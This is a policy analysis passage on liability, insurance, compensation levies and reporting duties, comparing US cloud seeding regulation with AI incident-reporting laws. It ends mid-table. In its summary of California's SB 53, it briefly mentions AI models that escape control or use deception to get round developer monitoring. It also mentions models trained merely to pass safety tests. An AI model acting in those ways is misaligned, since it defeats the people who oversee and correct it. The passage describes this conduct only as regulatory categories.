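Someone who sues a deployer has to prove that its AI system caused the harm, but under the exclusions, the deployer's insurer can then use that finding to refuse to pay. If the deployer has little money of its own, the claimant may win the case and collect nothing.

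Some insurers sell cover for AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) mentions new liability products from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, but *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, finds that exclusions are more common than explicit cover. In August 2026, Rosanes reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no state-licensed insurer sold a policy that replaced the excluded cover. If that remains true, a law requiring AI deployers to insure could work as a ban, as Davis feared would happen with cloud seeding.

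Insurers have a good reason for caution. They can cover house fires cheaply because few houses burn at once, but one faulty model update could harm every customer in the same week. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) adds this risk to the ordinary claims:

expected yearly claims = N × m + q × N × L

Here N is the number of customers, m the ordinary yearly claims per customer, q the yearly chance of a failure that affects everyone, and L the loss per customer from such a failure. With 100,000 customers, a 1% chance and a $50,000 loss, shared failures cost an average of $50 million a year. But a single failure would cost $5 billion, which could bankrupt an insurer that had saved only the average. The paper therefore proposes private insurance for ordinary errors and a pool or public fund for shared failures. Tran suggests layers of coverage like those for nuclear accidents.

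*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) proposes, more narrowly, that insurers compensate users of AI legal services without a lawsuit. This is a promising place to start because when someone misses a filing deadline on an AI system's advice, the date of the loss is known and the amount can often be calculated. The insurer would still have to check that the advice was wrong and that the user relied on it.

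### A levy on AI use

Hilbert suggests two possible models for AI: a levy with presumptions of causation, like the vaccine tax, or mandatory pooled insurance, like that of nuclear operators. Either would supplement lawsuits instead of replacing them. The basic rate for a levy is a simple division:

levy per unit = expected yearly harm / units of use

Hilbert gives a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. At about 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year. If chatbots caused 2% of these deaths, a share chosen purely for illustration, that would be 1,800 deaths a year. Compensating them at the vaccine programme's $250,000 per death would require $450 million a year, or an annual levy of 50 cents per user. Lawyers' fees made up about 31% of the vaccine programme's payments in the 2025 fiscal year. With the same share here, the levy would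 rise to about 72 cents.

However, the fund could not tell which 1,800 deaths the chatbots had caused. If its table presumed causation whenever a user died by suicide, it would make 90,000 awards costing $22.5 billion, or $25 per user. It could keep the levy at 50 cents by dividing the $450 million equally among the 90,000 families, as under proportional liability, but each would get only $5,000. A better rule might require a log showing that the chatbot had encouraged suicide in the week before the death. Because the companies hold the logs, the fund would also need to presume causation when a company had destroyed or withheld one.

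### Incentives to take care

A flat levy gives each company only a weak reason to make its product safer. Suppose a company with a third of all users could prevent 100 deaths a year. The fund would save $25 million, but the company's payments would fall by only about $8 million, so it would lose money on a safeguard costing $10 million. *Acting with AI* warns that insurance alone carries this risk of moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when others bear the cost. It suggests using logs to set lower premiums for systems with better safeguards. A fund could also charge more for models that give dangerous replies in tests, although companies might then train their models to pass the tests.

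Vaccine makers pay a flat tax too, but regulators require trials before approving a vaccine for sale. The United States requires no comparable approval for general-purpose chatbots, so a fund that replaced lawsuits would remove one of the main pressures on their developers. Tran adds that a state-funded scheme could leave the public covering the losses while companies keep the profits. Insurers might make developers somewhat more careful by inspecting them and setting their premiums, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that this can work only to the extent that developers are liable.

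The oil-spill scheme preserves more of the incentive to prevent spills because the shipowner's insurer pays first. The fund can also pay a victim and then take over the victim's claim against the owner, a right called subrogation. This could work well for AI, because a family would receive money soon after a death, and the fund could afford to hire experts to rerun the model and to pursue the developer.

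If a compensation fund replaced lawsuits, the loss of deterrence would depend on how much the lawsuits had provided. Cloud seeders have little to lose from lawsuits because plaintiffs don't win them, so even a small levy could give seeders more reason to be careful. Chatbot developers face dozens of pending lawsuits, and a fund that ended those cases would also end the discovery that may show what the companies knew.

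### Harms that leave nobody to pay

A compensation fund can pay only for injuries that somebody can recognise, such as a death, a missed court deadline or a lost job. It could pay all the workers dismissed from occupations exposed to AI, even if a third of them would have lost their jobs anyway, as in the earlier example. Insurance could pay a farmer who suspects that cloud seeding has reduced the rain whenever rainfall at a local gauge fell below a set level, whatever the reason.

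None of these methods suits a shift in public opinion, because the people whose views had changed would have no expenses to claim. Paying every voter a few cents from a fund would not correct an election result.

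## The duty to report weather modification

Anyone who seeds clouds in the United States has to report it to the federal government, even if nobody claims to have been harmed. This is an activity report, unlike an incident report, which is due only when something has gone wrong. Activity reports suit harms that are hard to trace, because the duty applies without anyone having to establish what caused a flood or drought. Congress created the present duty in 1971, and a federal audit in 2026 measured how well it works.

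### From the National Science Foundation to NOAA

The National Science Foundation ran the first federal reporting scheme. A 1958 law had authorised it to study weather modification, hold hearings and subpoena records. It began collecting reports in 1966 (Charak and DiGiulian, 1974, *Weather Modification Activity Reports*). Congress repealed the 1958 powers effective 1 September 1968 (U.S. Code, 2010), and for more than three years afterwards no federal agency had authority to collect reports.

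Congress restored the duty with the Weather Modification Reporting Act (*Public Law 92-205*, 1971). Under the Act, nobody may modify the weather, or try to, without sending the Secretary of Commerce whatever reports the Secretary requires. The Secretary assigned this work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and the first rules took effect on 1 November 1972.

By the end of 1973 NOAA had reports on 67 projects in 19 states, with target areas covering about 134,000 square miles. One company ran about a quarter of the projects. Two other projects used "cloud busters", pipes grounded in a water supply. Their operators hoped to change the weather by manipulating "orgone" energy, a supposed life force with no scientific basis, and had to report because the duty covers attempts. When reports on four projects were incomplete, NOAA's staff asked the operators for the missing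 information.

The Act exempts people working solely as federal employees, agents or contractors, but federal agencies agreed to report anyway from November 1973. Without that agreement, NOAA would have received no reports on flights like those that researchers made under contract to a federal bureau before the Rapid City flood.

### What operators must file

Part 908 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) contains the detailed rules, most of which date from 1976.

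| Document | Deadline | Main contents | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | At least 10 days before the project starts | Dates, sponsor, operator, purpose, equipment, seeding agents, safety procedures, and a map of the target and control areas | NOAA |
| Interim report | Within 45 days of 1 January, if the project is under way on that date | For each month, the days of activity, hours of operation and amount of each agent | NOAA |
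| Final report | Within 45 days of the project's end | The same figures as totals for the whole project, and the date of the last activity | NOAA |
| Daily log | Kept as the project runs | Position of each aircraft or generator, start and end times, and rate of release | The operator, for three years |

Operators who sign their contracts too late to meet the 10-day rule may file within 10 days of signing, with an explanation, so a project can begin before NOAA receives the report. An operator who discovers a significant error or changes its plans must send a correction.

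Anyone who sells equipment or materials knowing that the buyer will use them for weather modification must also record the buyer, quantity and date of each sale, and keep the records for three years. NOAA could use these records to find buyers who never filed a report.

NOAA must make the reports public "to the fullest practicable extent" and publish summaries from time to time. It may withhold confidential business information, except from a court that orders disclosure under suitable protection or when the public needs the information for its health or safety. The maximum penalty for a conviction of knowingly and willfully breaking the rules is a $10,000 fine. That limit dates from 1971 and would now be more than $60,000 if it had kept pace with inflation.

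### Activity and intention

The duty depends on activity, so an operator whose seeding does nothing files the same forms as one whose seeding precedes a flood. The forms do not require rainfall measurements or descriptions of damage. Operators who measure precipitation must keep the results, along with a note of "any unusual results", but only in their own files. That note is the closest thing to an incident report in the scheme, and the operator may discard it after three years. Diffuse harm can take longer than that to detect. In the earlier example of a ski resort that lost 10% of its snow, the loss stood out from chance only after about ten winters, and by then the logs from the first several could be gone.

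The other condition is intention, as the Act covers only activities meant to produce "artificial changes in the composition, behavior, or dynamics of the atmosphere". A power station that emits sulphur dioxide may alter the clouds downwind, but it does not have to report because altering clouds is not its purpose. A company that releases a balloonful of the same gas to cool the planet must report, however small the effect. Airlines do not have to report vapour trails either. Religious ceremonies meant to bring rain would be covered, so the regulations explicitly exempt them, along with lightning protection for buildings and the fans and small heaters that farmers use against frost.

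The intention test is practical because operators know what they are trying to do. A duty based on effects would require them to measure changes that decades of experiments have struggled to detect, and it would also cover factories, cities and irrigated farms. The drawback of the intention test is that a researcher looking for the cause of a dry year will find only deliberate attempts in the reports, although unintended pollution may have affected the clouds far more.

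### What the 2026 audit found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, published its audit of the scheme on 23 February 2026. As of February 2025, NOAA's public database held 1,084 files of reports, going back only to 1999. GAO drew a random sample of 111 files, which contained 169 reports. Staff checked each report by hand for 16 items that the regulations require and counted an error whenever an item was missing or incomplete.

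GAO estimated that 78% of initial reports had at least one error (95% confidence interval 68 to 86%), compared with 21% of interim and final reports (13 to 31%). The interim and final forms have fewer items and require no attachments, which may explain part of the gap.

Most of the errors involved maps. About 32% of initial reports had no map, and another 36% had an incomplete one, missing the control area, for example. Only about one initial report in ten had a complete map but an error elsewhere. NOAA could remove most of the errors by sending back any report without a complete map. At 169 reports for every 111 files, the database holds about 1,650 reports from 26 years, or little more than one a week, so the work would be modest.

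GAO's sample shows whether operators filled in the forms but can't establish that their entries were true. NOAA officials had heard of operators who filed incorrect or incomplete reports to protect trade secrets but could not confirm this. Honest figures can also mislead. The form for interim and final reports has no space for units, so one operator may enter grams and another pounds, which differ by a factor of 454. Some operators who burn flares report the weight of the whole flare, while others report only that of the active ingredient.

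GAO also looked for reports missing from the database. It compared the database with the public records of ten states and found that four had reported activities that were missing from it. Two operators provided emails and other evidence of reports they had sent to NOAA, but GAO could not find those reports in the database. NOAA does not know where some of the older reports are. It last published a summary in 1989.

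Officials told GAO that they do not actively look for missing reports, although they have written to operators when alerted by others. They have never imposed a fine. One state official said there was "really…no reason to report". The penalty applies only to knowing and willful violations, so it can hardly apply to someone who has never heard of the Act. NOAA relies mainly on word of mouth among operators to publicize the reporting requirements, and some of the operators and state officials GAO interviewed were confused about them.

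NOAA blames a lack of resources, and the Act's funding history partly supports that explanation. The last money Congress authorised specifically for the Act was $100,000 for fiscal year 1988, according to the U.S. Code. NOAA now pays for the work from its research office's general budget. Staff there check the reports and send them every three months to NOAA's library, which hosts the database but has no written agreement on how long to keep them. In 2024 NOAA set aside money to make the database searchable by location, but later cuts to staff and computing funds delayed the work.

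### Overseeing reports or overseeing seeding

NOAA objected that a draft of GAO's audit implied NOAA had more authority than it does. NOAA said that it oversees the reporting of weather modification, not weather modification itself, and GAO changed the wording to acknowledge this. NOAA also states on its public page, *Weather Modification Project Reports*, that it "does not regulate cloud seeding activities".

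The Act requires an operator to submit a report before seeding, but it gives NOAA no power to reject the project, attach conditions to it or order it to stop. If a report suggests that a project may depart significantly from the usual safety practices, the regulations direct NOAA to notify the operator and state officials, with recommendations where appropriate. Under the regulations, neither a warning nor the lack of one counts as approval.

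Someone has to read a report for its substance before giving such a warning, however, and GAO found that NOAA does not assess reports for scientific validity. NOAA is right that it cannot ground a plane, but it could find out much more about the flights than it does, because the Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce subpoena records and inspect premises. GAO's main findings still apply even on NOAA's narrower view of its job, since lost reports and missing maps are failures of reporting.

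In 1976 Congress ordered a study of weather modification that was to include options for a model regulatory code, according to the U.S. Code's *Weather Modification Activities or Attempts; Reporting Requirement* (2011). In 1979 the Commerce Department reported that a more comprehensive federal role would be warranted as techniques improved and private operators multiplied. NOAA is still the only federal agency with a statutory duty directed specifically at weather modification.

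### A form that solar geoengineering does not fit

The regulations have long covered releasing gases, liquids or particles to change how much sunlight the Earth or its clouds absorb or reflect. But the definitions used for the map are based on cloud seeding. A target area is the "ground area" where the operator expects the effects, and a control area is an untreated ground area chosen beforehand for comparison.

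A cloud-seeding company can map a target area and a control area by outlining one mountain range to seed and a neighbouring one to leave alone. Someone who sprays sea salt to brighten clouds over the ocean isn't targeting any particular ground. For particles released into the stratosphere, the target area is the whole planet, which leaves no control area. These operators can omit the map or draw one that means little, and either way a reader won't learn where to look for effects.

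Only four of the 1,084 files described solar geoengineering. NOAA had given them labels such as "marine boundary layer" and "air temperature reduction", or no label. One person GAO interviewed failed to find a report that was in the database and turned to the press instead. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to know where an operator was launching its material and how much it released, some EPA officials did not know that NOAA had a database.

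Friends of the Earth (2024), an environmental group, told NOAA that many geoengineering projects had gone ahead without the required reports. GAO confirmed one such case, in which the operator did not know about the Act until NOAA contacted it. Friends of the Earth also argued that the Act covers the removal of greenhouse gases, because it deliberately changes the composition of the atmosphere. The Act's wording allows this reading, but taken literally it would also cover planting trees to absorb carbon dioxide. This suggests that Congress would need to change the definition if it wanted greenhouse gas removal projects in the register.

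Even a properly filed report may not reach the people nearby. In 2024 the University of Washington tested cloud-brightening equipment in Alameda, California. The university had notified NOAA, as the House Science Committee (2026) acknowledges in a letter, but the city stopped the experiment, saying it had not known the project's full scope. GAO describes a similar case in an unnamed city, where local officials did not know that NOAA collected reports and halted a project because they lacked information about it.

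### What a complete register could do

With accurate maps, operators could tell whether someone else was already seeding the clouds they planned to use, and researchers could find unseeded areas to use as controls. Suppose seeding adds 10% to the snow on one mountain range, and a researcher compares it with a second range without knowing that another operator seeded half the storms there. The second range gains 5% on average, so the researcher measures an increase of only 4.8% (1.10 / 1.05). By the square rule for seeding trials, detecting an effect that small takes more than four times as many storms as detecting the true 10%.

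A register could also help rebut false claims, such as that seeding caused a flood where nobody had seeded. The more complete the register, the stronger the evidence from finding no record. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody seeded near a flooded valley. If the register contains 60% of all projects, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. If it contains 99%, the chance falls to about 1 in 400. Activities in four of ten states are missing from the database, so NOAA cannot rule out seeding with that much confidence.

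The register would also have to be prompt. NOAA usually posts reports within two months of the end of the fiscal quarter. An operator who filed on 1 October for seeding that began on 11 October would have met the deadline, but the public might not see the report until the end of February. The 10-day notice therefore gives hardly anyone except NOAA advance warning. After a disaster like the Texas flood of July 2025, people look for someone to blame long before NOAA posts the next reports.

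A register of this kind could not prove that seeding caused a loss. The reports give monthly totals, so they do not show whether a generator was running on a particular afternoon. In the Michigan hailstorm trial, both sides knew that the Holland generator had run from midnight to 11 a.m., but this did not settle whether the seeding had caused the hail. An operator would now record those hours in its log but not in its reports to NOAA.

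More detailed reports would help researchers estimate average effects, though less than the number of reports might suggest. In 2024 GAO suggested that NOAA's form could require operators to list the ingredients of their flares and provide statistics on how much precipitation seeding produced. Operators could take the ingredients from records, but they would have to estimate the precipitation. Those estimates could be biased however many were collected, because operators choose which clouds to seed and have an interest in the results.

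### After the audit

GAO recommended that NOAA write down how its staff should check reports, improve the instructions for the forms, including how to describe a target area for solar geoengineering, and regularly tell operators and state and local agencies about the law. NOAA agreed to all three recommendations. In May 2026, GAO still listed them as open, meaning it had not confirmed that NOAA had carried them out.

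The forms have stayed almost unchanged since 1974. A Colorado project that ran from November 2025 to late April 2026 filed its report on a version dated April 1981, which NOAA has approval to use until May 2027. The form has columns for silver iodide, carbon dioxide, urea and sodium chloride, and one headed "other", where sulphur dioxide used for geoengineering would have to go. NOAA had been considering changes before the audit. After a March 2024 petition to clarify the rules for solar geoengineering, the agency invited comments in its *Notice of Receipt and Request for Public Comment on Petition for Rulemaking*. By December 2025 it had not updated the forms.

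Congress has so far asked for information. In May 2026 the Republican leaders of the House Science Committee drafted a letter to NOAA about its oversight of geoengineering. Hiar (2026) reported in *GOP lawmakers question federal oversight of sunlight-blocking tech* that the committee had not formally sent it and was considering a different approach. Two days later the committee issued a version dated 22 May, which requests a staff briefing on how NOAA will carry out GAO's recommendations but does not propose funding or new powers.

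On 10 November 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill of nearly 400 pages renewing NOAA's weather programmes and sent it to the House. *Senate unanimously passes the Weather Act reauthorization bill* (Gerard, 2026) lists highlights on forecasts, radar and public warnings, but none on weather modification.

### State permits

Unlike NOAA, states can refuse to let an operator start, or set conditions the operator must meet first. GAO found that ten states had reported weather modification activities as of July 2025, and all ten required operators to get approval, such as a licence or permit, before starting. Colorado requires a periodic evaluation, several states require proof that the operator could pay damages, and after the Rapid City flood some made operators say in advance when they would stop seeding. GAO suggested in 2024 that more states could use permits to require evaluations.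 These would produce evidence about effects, which NOAA's forms do not collect.

Colorado also holds a public hearing before it grants a permit. On 14 October 2026, its Water Conservation Board heard a proposal from Rain Enhancement Technologies (2026) for a one-year project to increase snowfall in the Upper Yampa River basin by releasing charged particles instead of silver iodide. The company reported that nobody objected and that it hoped to start in November, once it had final approval. Unlike the federal scheme, a hearing lets residents speak before a project starts. But only residents who hear about it can take part, and a lack of objections is weak evidence that a project is harmless.

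State permits only partly fill the gap. GAO found that none of the ten states had rules specific to solar geoengineering. Hiar describes a one-page federal form as the only legal requirement for a company attempting it. However, some states have banned the practice, and federal air pollution law may apply, depending on the material and the amount. A permit also binds an operator only within the state that issues it. If a Colorado project changed the snowfall in Kansas, Kansas would have had no say in the permit, and its officials would depend on the federal register to learn of the project.

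## Public blame and state bans

People who blame cloud seeding for a disaster rarely get to court, but they can complain to legislators, who can ban seeding without any finding that it caused harm. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have done so.

### The Texas flood of July 2025

On 2 July 2025 the seeding company Rainmaker treated two clouds over Karnes County, southeast of San Antonio, for a local programme. The South Texas Weather Modification Association's *Seeding Report* (2025) logs the flight. The plane took off at 1:01 p.m., seeded the clouds at 1:08 and 1:12, and headed back at 1:20. The pilot burned 13 flares containing a total of 71.5 grams of silver iodide, and one flare containing 500 grams of salt.

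FOX 26 Houston's *What is cloud seeding and how does it work?* puts the flight about 130 miles southeast of the Kerr County area, where the flood struck. Bart Geerts, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Wyoming, told Science Feedback that it was at least 30 miles from the Guadalupe River's watershed. Both figures may be right, because the river flows southeast from Kerr County towards the coast and passes much closer to Karnes.

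On the night of 3 July the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry stalled over the hills of central Texas. Rain fell at 2 to 3 inches an hour at times, and at Hunt the river rose 26 feet in 45 minutes. The National Weather Service declared a flash flood emergency at about 4 a.m. on 4 July. By 15 July the known death toll was at least 134, including at least 37 children, according to FactCheck.org's *Weather Modification Played No Role in Texas Floods*.

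The accusations began within a day. *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding, not a corporation's cloud seeding* (Czopek, 2025) describes a post on X with screenshots of a NOAA document showing that Rainmaker was doing "rain enhancement" in Texas. The user claimed this was directly over the flooded areas. Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser, asked the company to respond. Others shared a map of the seeding programme, which EBU Spotlight's *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods* traced to the state regulator's website. By 8 July, one account's two posts on the subject had together drawn more than 5 million views (DW, *Fact check*, 2025).

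The documents were genuine, but they showed only where a programme operated. The flight log would show what the plane had done that week, but federal rules let operators keep those logs in their own files. Rainmaker's chief executive, Augustus Doricko, replied on X that the company had last flown on 2 July and that both clouds had dissipated between 3 and 4 p.m. that day.

### How meteorologists ruled seeding out

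Katja Friedrich, who has questioned Rainmaker's claims about how much water it produces, told FactCheck.org that seeding had no influence on the flood. Her research suggests that seeding material usually stays in the air for two to four hours, but the flood came about a day and a half after the flight.

The log records winds steering storms northwest at around 30 mph, roughly toward Kerr County, so the wind direction alone would not have cleared the company. But at that speed, air from Karnes County would have covered the 130 miles in a little over four hours, arriving at about 5:30 p.m. on 2 July. That was some 34 hours before the flood emergency, so the air would have left the area well before the flood. Sandra Yuter, an atmospheric scientist at North Carolina State University, used weather balloon data to calculate for DW that the air had moved at least 1,000 kilometres by 4 July.

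The amount of silver iodide, 71.5 grams, was also far too small. At the yield Rainmaker estimated for its Alaskan flights, it would add about 11 acre-feet of water. Rain falling at 2 inches an hour on 100 square miles delivers about 10,700 acre-feet every hour, so the seeding would have supplied less than four seconds' worth. Even if the yield in Texas was 100 times higher, the seeding would have matched only about six minutes of rain. Geerts said his group's models showed very little difference even if a plane had seeded the storm itself.

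Proving that seeding caused a flood takes a precise estimate of a small effect. To rule seeding out, a meteorologist only has to show that the largest plausible effect falls far short of what would matter, and a very rough estimate will do if the gap is wide enough. In Texas the gap was so wide that even large errors in the operators' own log would not have changed the conclusion.

The method fails when the alleged harm is about as small as the effect of seeding. If a farmer says that years of seeding upwind have cut rainfall by 3%, limits on timing, distance and quantity cannot exclude the claim, because studies do not rule out a change that small. The method also limits only the direct effect of seeding, so, as with the Rapid City flood, it cannot exclude a subtler influence on later storms.

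The state suspended seeding despite these reasons. Agri-Pulse reported that the suspension applied throughout Texas and stopped a team in the Panhandle, in the far north of the state, halfway through its season.

### What the three bans forbid

All three bans apply to releasing substances into the air for the "express purpose" of changing the weather, the temperature or sunlight. Like the federal reporting law, they therefore do not cover factories or ordinary aircraft exhaust.

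| State | In force from | Exceptions | Penalties | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 1 July 2024 | None | Misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $10,000 a day and a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day | None added |
| Florida | 1 July 2025 | None | Felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000 ($5,000 for aircraft operators) | Airports report equipped aircraft monthly, and the state takes complaints from the public |
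| Louisiana | 1 August 2025 | Firefighting, farming and forestry below 1,000 feet | No new penalty in the official digest | The state collects complaints from the public and publishes them |

The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) also repealed the state's rules on licences, proof that operators could pay damages, public notice and operators' records. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 95 (SB 46)* (2025) ended licensing and the evaluation of seeding projects. Both states replaced operators' records with reports from people who think they have seen weather modification. These reports are poor evidence because a bystander cannot tell from the ground what a plane is releasing or why.

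The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Opinion No. 25-06* (2025) concludes that the state can probably enforce its ban against ground generators, but that a court might find that federal aviation law overrides the ban for aircraft releases in navigable airspace.

Many other states have considered bans. Hester and Segall's *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 directed at weather modification, solar geoengineering or both. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) covers only solar geoengineering and counts 37 states. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* reports that legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in the 2026 session and that one became law. The federation still lists only three states with bans, so the new law may be narrower than a ban.

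The day after the flood, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia announced a bill modelled on Florida's. Her Clear Skies Act would have made weather modification a federal crime, but it did not pass.

### The campaign in the courts

The GeoFight, a conservative anti-geoengineering group launched in February 2026, is also preparing lawsuits against companies that plan to reflect sunlight, as Hiar (2026) reports in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification*. Its leaders are lawyers who also make unfounded claims that aircraft spray communities with toxins. One target is Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli startup. In *When Silence Becomes Consent*, the group objects that private companies could alter the atmosphere without public knowledge or democratic consent.

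The group's first case is in federal court in Denver. According to *The Geofight*, a sympathetic account in the newsletter freedombrigadenation, an atmospheric scientist alleges that historical weather records were manipulated and destroyed to justify geoengineering. Because the claim is about records, the scientist would not have to prove that anyone had changed the weather, something that people who sued cloud seeders failed to prove.

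### Arguments for and against bans

The best argument for a ban is that people can reasonably want a say in what a company releases above them, even if harm is unproven or the effect is slight. A Louisiana legislator who sponsored a ban, quoted by News From The States, said she did not feel that anyone in the state had given permission for weather modification. Residents of Homer, Alaska, objected in similar terms after Rainmaker's drones flew nearby in August 2026 without their knowledge.

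Another reason to ban seeding is precaution. Someone harmed by seeding has almost no chance of winning damages, so the state cannot rely on lawsuits to make operators careful and has to act before the release. The public record gives little reassurance, since federal auditors found missing reports and incomplete maps. But requiring permits also lets the state act before a release, so these concerns justify a total ban only if officials cannot be trusted to run a permit system, or if no amount of seeding is acceptable.

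Some supporters of state bans also rely on false claims. One Louisiana sponsor said that aircraft were spraying sulphur dioxide, but there is no evidence of this. Hester and Segall estimate that about 10% of Americans believe in "chemtrails", the theory that aircraft vapour trails contain toxic chemicals. They add that many people outside this group also want accountability.

Opponents object that the bans address effects nobody has shown. Florida's law had produced no documented violations by mid-2026. Nobody was running a seeding programme in the state when the ban passed, which supports Hester and Segall's main point, but they are wrong that the banned activity had never occurred there. Federal researchers seeded clouds over south Florida in the 1970s. A ban also stops the outdoor experiments that could show whether the feared effects are real.

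Losing water would matter more in the West. Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming all have seeding programmes, and legislators in each have proposed bans. The amount of water these states would lose is uncertain because it is unclear how much seeding produces. Supporters of seeding in North Dakota cite a study that found wheat yields 13% higher in seeded counties than in unseeded ones between 1989 and 2018. But the counties were not chosen at random, so differences in soil, farming or natural rainfall could account for part of the gap.

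Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, which includes Homer, chose permits. On 20 October 2026 its assembly required anyone planning to modify the weather to disclose the plans and get permission, or face a fine. Several US states have required permits for decades, although Craig Segall, who also co-wrote the paper against bans, claims in the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) that no government in the world had done this before the borough did. The borough's rule is unusual because a local government adopted it and because it also covers solar geoengineering.

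### Employers who blame AI for layoffs

While Rainmaker had a strong incentive to deny causing the Texas flood, an employer that cuts jobs may gain by naming AI as the cause, because investors prefer a company that is automating to one that is short of customers. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million US job cuts announced in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks them.

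Some of these statements are plausible. In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said AI agents had let the software company cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Chatbots can do much of that work. But the company said it had moved hundreds of these people to other jobs, so the drop does not equal the number of layoffs.

Other company statements are weaker evidence that AI caused job cuts. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it told staff that AI was a reason to become leaner. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and blamed excess layers of management. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey credited AI tools when his payments company, Block, cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, and its shares jumped. But Block's workforce had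 more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, so it might have cut many of those jobs anyway.

Employers also give different answers to different audiences. New York State added a checkbox for automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that no company had yet ticked it. Ticking the box earns a company no reward from investors and may lead to awkward questions, so the empty boxes are not good evidence that AI eliminated no jobs.

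Part of the confusion is over what it means to cut jobs "because of AI." A company may cut staff because software already does their work, because managers expect it soon will, or because the company needs money to buy AI hardware. Studies that compare whole occupations cannot show which reason applied at a particular firm.

A company's own records could be used to check whether AI replaced its workers, much as the flight log was used in Texas. The date the system went into use would show that it had not replaced workers dismissed earlier. The amount of work it did would set an upper limit on the jobs it replaced. Suppose a company dismisses 1,000 support workers and says AI took over their work. Its logs show that the system resolved 2.4 million queries in a year without human help, and each used to take a worker 10 minutes. That is 400,000 hours of work, or 250 full-time jobs at 1,600 hours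 a year. The other 750 dismissals need another explanation, such as falling sales or an expectation that the system would improve.

The limit does not show whether the company would have kept those 250 people without AI. Staffing plans and sales forecasts from before it bought the system would help answer that question, as would a count of the posts it later refilled or sent to contractors. The best evidence would come from giving the system to randomly chosen teams first and comparing their staffing with that of the teams still waiting. The company could do this in a few months, but it would have to decide to before cutting the jobs.

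## Reporting and disclosure duties for AI

A company that uses its logs to work out how many jobs its AI replaced, or how often its chatbot gives dangerous replies, rarely has to disclose the result. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to require AI developers to report to governments, but mostly after a serious accident. US cloud seeders must report their seeding whether or not anything goes wrong.

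### The rules in December 2026

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
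- The model materially contributes to a catastrophe, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured.
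- The model uses deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last kind of incident can occur without injury or loss. Legislators narrowed some categories in earlier drafts to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Another Assembly analysis describes an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, but the enacted law has none.

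New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments aligning it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) defines incidents as California's law does, but it gives developers 72 hours to report them instead of 15 days. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state until they register.

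Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the developer, must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers decided to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers.

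Article 55 of the same Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, has applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply, including deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must still meet the legal duty in some other way.

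The newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

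| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | None; the dates are fixed |
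| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | No report to government among the dated commitments |
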